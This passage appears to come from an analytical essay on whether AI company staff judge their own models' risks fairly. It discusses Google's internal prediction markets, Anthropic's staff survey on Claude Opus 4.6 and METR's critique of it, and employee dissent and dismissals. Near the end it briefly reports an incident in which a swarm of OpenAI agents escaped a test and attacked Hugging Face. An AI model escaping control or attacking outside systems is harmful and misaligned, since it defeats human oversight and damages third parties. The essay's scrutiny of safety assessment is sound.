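| Product quality | 9 points too high | Quite possibly |
| Demand for Google's products | 4 points too high | Quite possibly |
| Outside events that affected Google | 11 points too low | Unlikely |

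Employees were most over-optimistic about deadlines, which they had the most power to meet. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias at Koch Industries, an American industrial group, where a small team of chosen employees bet on outside matters such as commodity prices and elections. The difference matters for AI companies because "our safeguards will be ready by the launch" is a prediction about one's own work.

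Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. It would require Google to have done worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, yet its share price more than tripled over the period. Most of that rise came in 2005, when the bets were also most over-optimistic.

Some employees may also have bet on their own projects to impress their managers, since the prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website. If so, the prices partly reflect what staff wanted others to think. But the optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. A wish to impress managers would not explain that, so some of the optimism was probably sincere.

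### Did being close to a project help?

Cowgill and Zitzewitz could match bets to jobs. They counted people working on a project as insiders, along with their friends, as named in a company survey. Insiders made about 10% of the trades. They were more likely than others to be on the optimistic side, and they did not reliably make or lose money. When the two groups are separated, the friends' extra optimism is statistically significant, but the project members' could be chance.

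Surprisingly, insiders did not make money, even though they should have known better than anyone whether a project was running late. One explanation is that excessive optimism cancelled out the advantage of knowing more. The product managers' forecasts are consistent with this. Before opening a market on demand for a product, the organisers asked the product's manager to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, which amounts to a forecast. Market prices from the first day of trading had an average squared error 27% lower than the managers' forecasts. However, the managers may not have tried very hard, since nobody was rewarding them for accuracy.

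Employees who knew Google well but did not necessarily work on the project did better. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe long-serving software engineers at headquarters as less optimistic and more profitable than other traders. The detailed results link these advantages to different traits. Engineers made more money but were not clearly less optimistic. Staff at headquarters were somewhat less optimistic, though this could be chance, and recent recruits were more optimistic than long-serving staff.

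Most of those recruits had come straight from university. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that the recruits may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts. AI companies have grown so fast that most of their staff are new too. But many of them have years of experience elsewhere, so they may not make the same mistake.

Prices for the best outcomes were about 21 points too high at the start of the period, but this bias had essentially disappeared by the end. Traders who had made money before tended to bet against optimistic prices and to keep making money, while less successful traders were more likely to stop. Traders with more practice avoided some other pricing errors, but practice alone did not clearly make them less optimistic. The market therefore improved partly because people learned and partly because less successful traders left.

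Knowledge helped when employees could test it against results every three months, but being close to the project gave them no measurable advantage. An AI company could apply this finding by asking engineers from other teams to judge whether a model's safeguards will be ready. They would understand the technology without having to defend the work. But they would still own shares in the company and believe in its mission, so this would reduce only the bias that comes from working on the project.

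Agreement among ten engineers on one floor would also be weaker evidence than it appeared, because they may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets. Google moved people between desks about every 90 days, and their bets became similar only after they became neighbours, so seating like-minded people together does not fully explain the similarity.

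### Keeping score

An AI company could create similar feedback by asking its evaluators for predictions that events will soon test, such as the chance that someone will publish a working jailbreak within 30 days of a model's release. A common way to score such a prediction is the squared difference between the stated chance, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

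score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. If a jailbreak appears, an evaluator who said 10% scores 0.81 and one who said 60% scores 0.16. A single score means little, but after fifty predictions the company would know which evaluators to trust on that kind of question, and whether they all tended to underestimate the risk. It still would not know whom to trust about catastrophes, because skill at predicting jailbreaks may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

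Managers may not welcome the information. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior managers at other companies closed or restricted internal markets after the markets predicted problems with projects. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes trying to start a market on safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. A vice-president told him that the market would help divisions share information, which was a problem because the vice-president's own division was trying to restrict that sharing.

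Schwarz later founded a second prediction market at Google, where he saw a case in which being close to the work seems to have helped. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's executives rushed to respond to its success. According to Schwarz, most employees who worked on or used Google's own language models were much less surprised than management. This is one person's recollection, not a measurement. But it makes sense that people who tried the models every day knew what they could do, even if they would have been poor judges of when their own product would be ready.

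### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Experts can misjudge even work they have just finished. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use AI. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked in advance were also wrong, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

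The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the trial was small and its results were compatible with anything from about 2% to nearly 40%. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss. They knew their projects extremely well and had just done the work, but they could not compare a task with the same task done the other way, so they lacked the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

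The trial is weak evidence about today's tools. In February 2026 METR reported on a later experiment, in which programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI is likely to help most with those tasks. So the programmers in 2025 misjudged AI's effect on their own work, but it would probably also have been a mistake to assume that AI would keep slowing programmers down.

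The trial also does not measure bias towards an employer. The programmers did not work for an AI company, and overrating AI would not always help such a company. A researcher who thinks a model speeds up her work more than it does may report that it has crossed the research-automation threshold when it has not, which could lead to extra safeguards and delay. The same mistake could make her too confident in a safety test that an AI system helped her write. AI companies should therefore measure how much a model helps their staff where they can, instead of asking them.

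### Trading bias for ignorance

Outside judges may avoid insiders' bias, but they often can't see the model before its release, or can use only the version that customers will get. They may have a few days to test something that staff have worked with for months. They may also not know how the company trained it, which can change what a test result means. For example, an outsider would be reassured if a model refused every dangerous request in a well-known test, but an insider might know that the training data included very similar questions, which makes the result weaker evidence of safety.

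The trade-off can be put in numbers. Suppose that evaluators rate a model's danger on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge's average squared error is the square of her bias plus the variance of her random error. Let the insider have a bias of 5 points and random errors with a standard deviation of 4, while the outsider has no bias but random errors with a standard deviation of 10:

- Insider: 5² + 4² = 41
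- Outsider: 0² + 10² = 100

The biased insider is much the better judge. But averaging shrinks only the random part, so for groups of n independent judges the errors are

- Insiders: 25 + 16/n
- Outsiders: 100/n

With four judges in each group, the insiders' error is 29 and the outsiders' is 25, so the outsiders are now slightly better.

This assumes that each outsider makes different mistakes. If none of them knows how the company trained the model, they will tend to make the same ones. Suppose 60 of each outsider's error of 100 comes from this shared ignorance. A group of n outsiders then has an error of 60 + 40/n, which is worse than the insiders' error however many outsiders the company invites. If the company gave them enough information to reduce the 60 to 10, four outsiders would have an error of 20, clearly lower than that of four insiders.

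A company that invites a dozen outside experts but tells them little may get a worse assessment than its own staff would have produced. It would do better to invite a few and answer their questions fully.

An outsider judging a product's safety must get most of her answers from insiders, who may pass on their bias along with their knowledge. The risk is smaller if they give her facts she can check, such as training records and the results of failed tests, and let her draw the conclusion. An employee who explains why an alarming result is nothing to worry about may be right, but an outsider who accepts the explanation is relying on the employee's judgment instead of her own.

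## A test case: sixteen employees judge whether a model crosses a threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace one of its junior researchers. It could no longer determine this from its automated tests, so it relied mainly on the opinions of sixteen employees. Outsiders can follow this assessment more closely than most because Anthropic published the employees' answers and METR later examined how the company had collected and used them.

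A model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.6 system card that handling most of a junior researcher's short tasks was not enough. The model would also have to work reliably on long ones.

Anthropic's rules required a certain level of security against theft for any model that crossed the threshold, and Opus 4.6 already had it. The rules also required a written case that identified the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for any model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 shortly after the launch. Deciding that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice, so staff had less reason than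 usual to hope for a particular answer.

Some critics thought much more was at stake. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believed Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development.

The answer also mattered for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low" because the model was not capable enough. If Anthropic had been less sure of this, it would have had to write a more comprehensive report.

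### Why the tests no longer helped

Anthropic had designed its tests to show when a model has not crossed the threshold. A model that fails at basic parts of a researcher's job cannot do the whole job, but passing does not show whether it can. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

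The most striking result came from a task to make a piece of code run faster. The model made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. The model still failed some tasks, such as writing a full compiler for an unusual programming language. But the gap between the two scaffolds suggested that the standard tests were missing some of its ability.

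### From five yeses to none

Anthropic asked sixteen technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its system card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

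Staff said the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of things in large codebases. Several also thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, because with some help it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day. The median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

Anthropic's wording became more confident from one document to the next. In the system card, it published the original split, called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone". In the risk report, it wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Part of this change is reasonable, because the risk report was about automating research as a whole, which is much harder than replacing one junior employee. But the risk report did not mention that five people had at first answered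 differently.

### METR's review

METR began its official review in March. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Its main criticisms of the survey were:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%.
- One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.
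- People often misjudge how AI affects their work, as METR had found in its own trial with programmers.
- Anthropic had followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

METR also objected to the survey's wording, which it thought could have influenced the answers, though it classed this as a minor issue. Anthropic had named the survey after the higher safety level it was trying to rule out, and had labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic was more balanced in the survey's opening line, where it told staff that their answers would help to rule the level "out or in".

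The review has two versions. METR wrote the second assuming that Anthropic would correct the risk report, so it dropped the criticism about the missing answer. METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first published it.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR may still have softened its language to avoid a veto, though its conclusion was unflattering. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

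### Why "below 50%" does not mean "very low"

Suppose all fifteen people who answered thought there was a 1% chance that the model could do the job within three months. All fifteen would choose "unlikely". If they all thought the chance was 40%, all fifteen would still choose "unlikely". The answers are certain in both cases, so the ratio of their probabilities is

1¹⁵ / 1¹⁵ = 1,

and the survey gives no reason to believe one figure over the other. Asking 1,500 people would not help.

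The original answers contained more information. Count the eleven people who said "unlikely" as 0%, and the other five as 50%, the lowest figure consistent with their answers. The average is then

(11 × 0% + 5 × 50%) / 16 ≈ 16%.

So even on the most reassuring interpretation, staff at first put the chance at about one in six. After the follow-ups, their average could have been anything from zero to just under 50%.

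Replacing a junior researcher is not itself a catastrophe, so Anthropic's conclusion could be right even if the chance of that was high. The overall risk is

P(model is capable) × P(catastrophe, if it is capable).

Anthropic does not define "very low", but suppose it means less than 0.1%. If the chance that the model is capable is 1%, the conclusion holds as long as a capable model would cause a catastrophe less than 10% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this figure has to be below 0.25%. Anthropic could have argued for a figure that low, but its risk report relied only on the model's limited capabilities.

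In Anthropic's defence, the dangerous ability it had in mind was automating nearly all the research in an important field. Someone who sees a 40% chance that a model can replace a junior researcher may still think this greater ability is very unlikely. METR replied that progress could speed up dangerously before AI could do that. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, people might only have to choose the direction of the research.

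Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic asked the wrong question. He argues that even a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold should trigger the stronger safeguards, because the company is supposed to rule that out, not just find it unlikely. He still thinks Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with its existing safeguards.

### What counts in Anthropic's favour

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated much of any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

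Anthropic was therefore probably right, but this does not show that it judged the evidence well, because nobody knew at the time what months of public use would reveal. Anthropic did have some evidence that it left out of the report, such as examples of the model's mistakes, and it later shared this with METR. METR said this evidence made the risk look meaningfully lower, though not low enough to settle the matter.

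The follow-ups may also have been harmless. METR had no reason to think that they had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic published the five answers in the system card, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted to hide the disagreement among its staff. This is good evidence against deliberate deception but weaker evidence against unconscious bias, because people who sincerely believe a reassuring conclusion have no reason to hide answers they have explained away.

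### Rechecking only the unwelcome answers

If an auditor asks for more evidence only when a figure makes the client look bad, the accounts will end up too favourable. Each correction she makes may be justified, but she will miss the errors in the client's favour.

The same can happen in a survey. Suppose four of the sixteen employees really thought the model could replace a junior researcher, and twelve did not. Two of the twelve misread the question as easier than it was and said yes, while one of the four misread it as harder and said no. These figures are hypothetical, but they produce the five yeses and eleven noes that Anthropic first received.

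| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| True opinions | 4 | 12 |
| First answers | 5 | 11 |
| After rechecking only the yeses | 3 | 13 |
| After rechecking everyone | 4 | 12 |

Anthropic's result was more extreme, since by its count none of the five kept their answer. If the question confused all five, it may well have confused some of the eleven too. For example, someone who thought it was about replacing an experienced researcher would have said "unlikely". Anthropic does not report checking for this.

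It made sense to ask about inconsistent answers, just as an auditor should investigate odd figures. But Anthropic contacted all five employees, though only some of them had given inconsistent answers. It would have been fairer to contact everyone whose answers conflicted, including anyone who said the model had made them several times more productive but was unlikely to replace a junior colleague. Missing a dangerous ability is usually worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, so the reassuring answers deserved at least as much checking as the alarming ones.

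### Was this bias?

The case fits several explanations, which further studies could help to separate.

| Explanation | What may have happened | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff gave the answer that protected the value of their shares | Compare answers by size of holding, for Anthropic's model and a rival's |
| Identity | Staff wanted to believe that their company had the risk under control | Ask researchers at universities and rival companies to judge the same model |
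| Honest misreading | Staff had different thresholds in mind | Put the same clarifying question to all sixteen |
| Poor survey design | The wording and the choice of answers made the result look reassuring | Give half the staff a neutral version that accepts any percentage |

Money is probably the weakest explanation. A model that could replace researchers would have pleased many investors, and crossing the threshold would have cost Anthropic little. Identity could matter in a less obvious way, since a researcher may not like to think that a machine could do a junior version of her job. The complaints about "taste" are consistent with that reluctance, but also with the model actually lacking taste.

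Mowshowitz also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who saw a clear potential for groupthink and professional or social pressure. An anonymous survey would help test this, but anonymity would have prevented Anthropic from contacting the five.

Poor survey design could have produced the whole result even if all sixteen employees had answered without bias. In that case, whoever designed or summarised the survey might have been biased. Staff gave their productivity gains as percentages, so the main question could have had a finer scale too. Someone who already expected the model to fall short might not have noticed that the question needed one.

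Most of the flaws also made the model look safer. They include the high upper limit for "unlikely", the label on the table, the one-sided follow-ups and the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no. METR found another in the risk report, where Anthropic left out that the improvements to the scaffolding were supposed to be "modest". This made the survey look like stronger evidence than it was. If each of these five flaws had been equally likely to lean either way, the chance that all of them would favour reassurance would be

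(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3%. That exaggerates the evidence of bias, because the flaws are not independent of each other. METR was also checking an argument that the risk was low, so it was most likely to find flaws that made the argument look too strong. The pattern is a reason to suspect bias in how Anthropic handled the survey, but it says little about the sixteen people who took it.

METR's remedies would take little effort. It suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample and more detail about how long staff had used the model. Anthropic could also track evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently its methods use computing power.

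### Before and after Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, describes a different survey. Eighteen employees, most among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic had decided in advance that it could rule out the model having crossed the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median gain in productivity was less than threefold. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

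Anthropic did not set a rule in advance for Opus 4.6. The first answers would have met the old rule without any follow-ups, since 5 out of 16 is 31% and the median gain was only twofold. Anthropic therefore had no obvious need to change anyone's answer, which makes it less likely that it contacted the five to get the verdict it wanted. But without a rule, nobody can say how many yeses would have changed the verdict.

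| Model | Who took part | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | None said yes | Tests, impressions and a survey with a rule set in advance |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in a wider range of roles | 5 said yes at first, none after follow-ups by Anthropic's count | The survey, with no rule set in advance |
| Mythos Preview | 18 staff | 1 said yes, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | The judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer |

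The surveys are hard to compare because the questions and the people changed. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a larger advance than its earlier trend predicted, but the share of staff who gave it at least an even chance was 28%, slightly lower than the share who had first said yes for Opus 4.6. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much, but the lack of a clear increase suggests that the surveys were a poor way to track how capable the models were becoming.

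Anthropic did not ask anyone to clarify their answers about Mythos Preview. It suspected that follow-ups would lower the numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6, so it published the original answers but discounted them. This was more open than replacing the answers, but Anthropic also used one set of selective follow-ups as a reason to expect the next group's yes answers to be mistaken.

By then Anthropic had also moved to its current threshold, which is whether a model could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. A sceptic could say that the company raised the threshold just as its models were approaching it. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and that it expects doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling its researchers' output. The higher threshold leaves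 more room for error, since a model that cannot replace a junior researcher cannot replace the entire staff.

The decision about Mythos Preview rested mainly on the impression of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was hard to show to others. The company published examples of the model's failures to illustrate its limits. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show that the model makes strange mistakes, but not how often. Readers would also need examples of the model's successes and of junior researchers' mistakes to judge whether it could replace researchers.

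For some later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model did not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any error in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one.

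In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to the investment platform Webull, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It had grown less sure of this because its tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report. A reviewer would have had a harder task than METR did in the spring, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI.

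## What internal dissent shows

Some of the sixteen employees at first gave a more alarming answer about Opus 4.6, which outsiders know because Anthropic published what they had said. Audit firms rarely reveal this kind of internal disagreement. One partner signs the opinion, and if a junior colleague thinks the client has overvalued an asset, her objection stays in working papers that investors never see. AI company staff also argue about the dangers of their own products in open letters and in resignation posts that millions of people read.

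This openness supports the argument that employees aren't very biased. If money determined what they believed, hardly any would call their own work dangerous. Many do, and a few give up money to say so, which suggests that their beliefs don't simply follow their interests.

The argument is right about that, but expected bias is an average, so many individuals can disagree with their employer even when judgments favour it overall. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors working for the company rejected its accounting 71% of the time. Their refusals alone would have made them look independent, but they still approved the accounting more often than auditors working for an investor did. A dissenting employee can also be biased towards her employer. If she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, she sounds alarmed, but she might have said 30% if she had never worked there.

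### What it costs to disagree

Dissent is better evidence of what someone believes when it costs her something.

| What the employee does | Who hears it | What it may cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees in private | Friends and colleagues | Very little, unless somebody passes it on |
| Objects internally | Managers, sometimes the board | Goodwill, perhaps a promotion |
| Signs an open letter | The public | Little if her employer agrees with it, much more if it criticises her employer |
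| Blows the whistle | A journalist, regulator or other outsider | Her job, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Resigns | Her employer, and the public if she explains why | Future pay, unvested shares and her say in what the company does next |

Few employees will dissent if it requires a large sacrifice, so we learn a lot about only a handful of them. A form of dissent that requires little sacrifice can attract a thousand people, but we learn less about each one.

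Employees risk the least when they disagree in private, and outsiders seldom see this kind of dissent. They saw some of it in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was a good thing.

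The job had apparently not convinced these employees that AI was safe. They were worried and kept their worry from the public, which is knowing silence. But people choose whom they chat with, so "all" may mean a few dozen like-minded friends. The messages are not evidence of what colleagues who were never in the group believed.

### When leaving put earned shares at risk

An employee who resigns normally loses her future pay and any unvested shares. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise, and that those who refused could lose even their vested shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company dropped the terms that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

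These terms make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before then. A researcher who resigned in 2023 and said nothing may have been content or may have signed the terms. People who signed also risked more by speaking than the employees in Call and colleagues' study of stock options and whistleblowing, who risked a fall in the value of their options but not the loss of the options.

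The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Hill, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) adds that they wanted protection for staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

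Six of the letter's 13 signers were anonymous, which is some evidence that they expected to be punished for signing. However, the signers asked only for the freedom to raise concerns and did not claim that any particular model was unsafe.

### A letter that the companies supported

Two years later, far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with a different request. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. One version of the letter's web page lists 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies.

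The employees who signed the letter were hardly defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from both companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

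Some signatories were still cautious. As of 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). That is about half the proportion for the 2024 letter. The difference fits the idea that agreeing with one's employer is safer than criticising it, but the 2024 letter had only 13 signatories, too few for a firm comparison. Some of the anonymous signatories of the newer letter may also have worked for companies that did not endorse it.

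An employee who calls for all AI companies to slow down risks less money than one who calls for her own company to stop alone. Suppose a company would lose 20% of its value if it stopped alone for six months, but only 4% if its rivals stopped too. A researcher with $3 million of equity would lose $600,000 in the first case and $120,000 in the second. A joint slowdown could even benefit the leading companies, because it might keep smaller rivals from catching up. The Irish Times reports that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a break among themselves.

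The letter also did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz praises its wording because people could sign without believing that the time to act has come or endorsing a particular view of the danger. He also takes the signatures as proof that many employees are "terrified". The broad wording weakens that inference, because someone who puts the risk of disaster at 2% could sign as comfortably as someone who puts it at 40%, just as both could tick "unlikely" in Anthropic's survey.

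We also can't infer much from the signatures about the employees who didn't sign. The signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, so even if every signatory had worked there, more than three-quarters of its staff would not have signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, or never got round to it.

The letter is evidence against the crude suspicion that AI staff deny any danger from their work. But its main premise is that AI may soon automate AI research, which many investors would consider good news. It did not address the safeguards on any model, a subject on which an equity stake is more likely to bias employees.

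### Jacob Coxon and his shares

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincere belief. He left Anthropic after four months, and he told Axios, in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested, so he gave up all of his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Outsiders who suspect that frightening talk about AI is advertising have less reason to suspect him of it.

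The size of Coxon's sacrifice is unclear. Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, so much of what he gave up was pay for work he had not yet done. Anyone who resigns loses that. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. At a Stanford University event in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV.

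The answer may have hurt his moral standing, but it barely weakens his warning. The shares he kept make the warning more credible, because he had criticised OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and his shares could lose value if governments or investors acted on what he said.

His comments about Anthropic were also milder than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners. Even the best-known dissenter of 2026 was therefore not claiming that Anthropic had misjudged a particular model. Agreeing or disagreeing with him about the race does not commit anyone to a view on whether the company's safety assessments were accurate or biased.

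At Stanford, Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back. This is awkward for someone known for resigning to admit, which is a reason to believe him. It also points to a non-financial drawback of resigning, since someone who leaves no longer takes part in the company's next safety assessment.

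### When the most worried people leave

Suppose that a company has 100 employees who each estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Fifty of them say 2%, thirty say 10% and twenty say 40%. The average is

(50 × 2% + 30 × 10% + 20 × 40%) / 100 = 12%.

If half of the people who say 40% resign, the average becomes

(50 × 2% + 30 × 10% + 10 × 40%) / 90 ≈ 8.9%.

The company's staff now look about a quarter less worried overall, though nobody has changed their mind. The median falls further, from 6% to 2%. If the company surveyed its staff before and after, it might report growing confidence even though everyone answered honestly.

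If the people who said 40% were badly wrong, their departure lowered the average and moved the company's view closer to the truth. But the average would have fallen by the same amount if they were right, so we can't tell from the fall whether they were wrong. Those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's decisions, even though the resignations may look like proof that it tolerates independent minds.

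Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months leading up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for it. He also told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. If he was right, some worried employees had left and some who stayed were saying less in public.

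Departures continued at several companies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI within a week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page letter. Their exact reasons varied, so a resignation doesn't necessarily mean that the person thought the risk was high.

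Hiring, by contrast, can raise the average level of worry among a company's employees. John Schulman and Jan Leike, two of the prominent people who left OpenAI in 2024, joined Anthropic. A move like that lowers the average at one company and may raise it at the other, without changing the average across the industry. A company that advertises its concern for safety will also attract applicants who share it.

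Hiring can change the average a lot at companies that grow quickly. If the 90 people left in the example hire another 90, the newcomers need to put the risk at about 15% on average to bring the company's average back to 12%. That is far below the 40% estimate of the people who left. Most of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024, so its recruits' views probably affect its average more than those of the few who resign, but nobody outside the company knows what the recruits think.

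A company could reduce the distortion by asking departing employees for their estimates and reporting them alongside those of current staff. In the example, including the ten leavers would restore the 12%. The leavers' knowledge would be out of date within months because they could no longer see new test results. But a company that publishes only what its current staff think should at least say how many people left and what they thought.

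### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator examining the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

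The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI began looking for the source of a news story claiming that a new technique made its Astra model more powerful but revealed less of the model's thinking. Investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at another organisation. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

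| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR and other outsiders | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | It had no problem with her access itself |

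All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Wang says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

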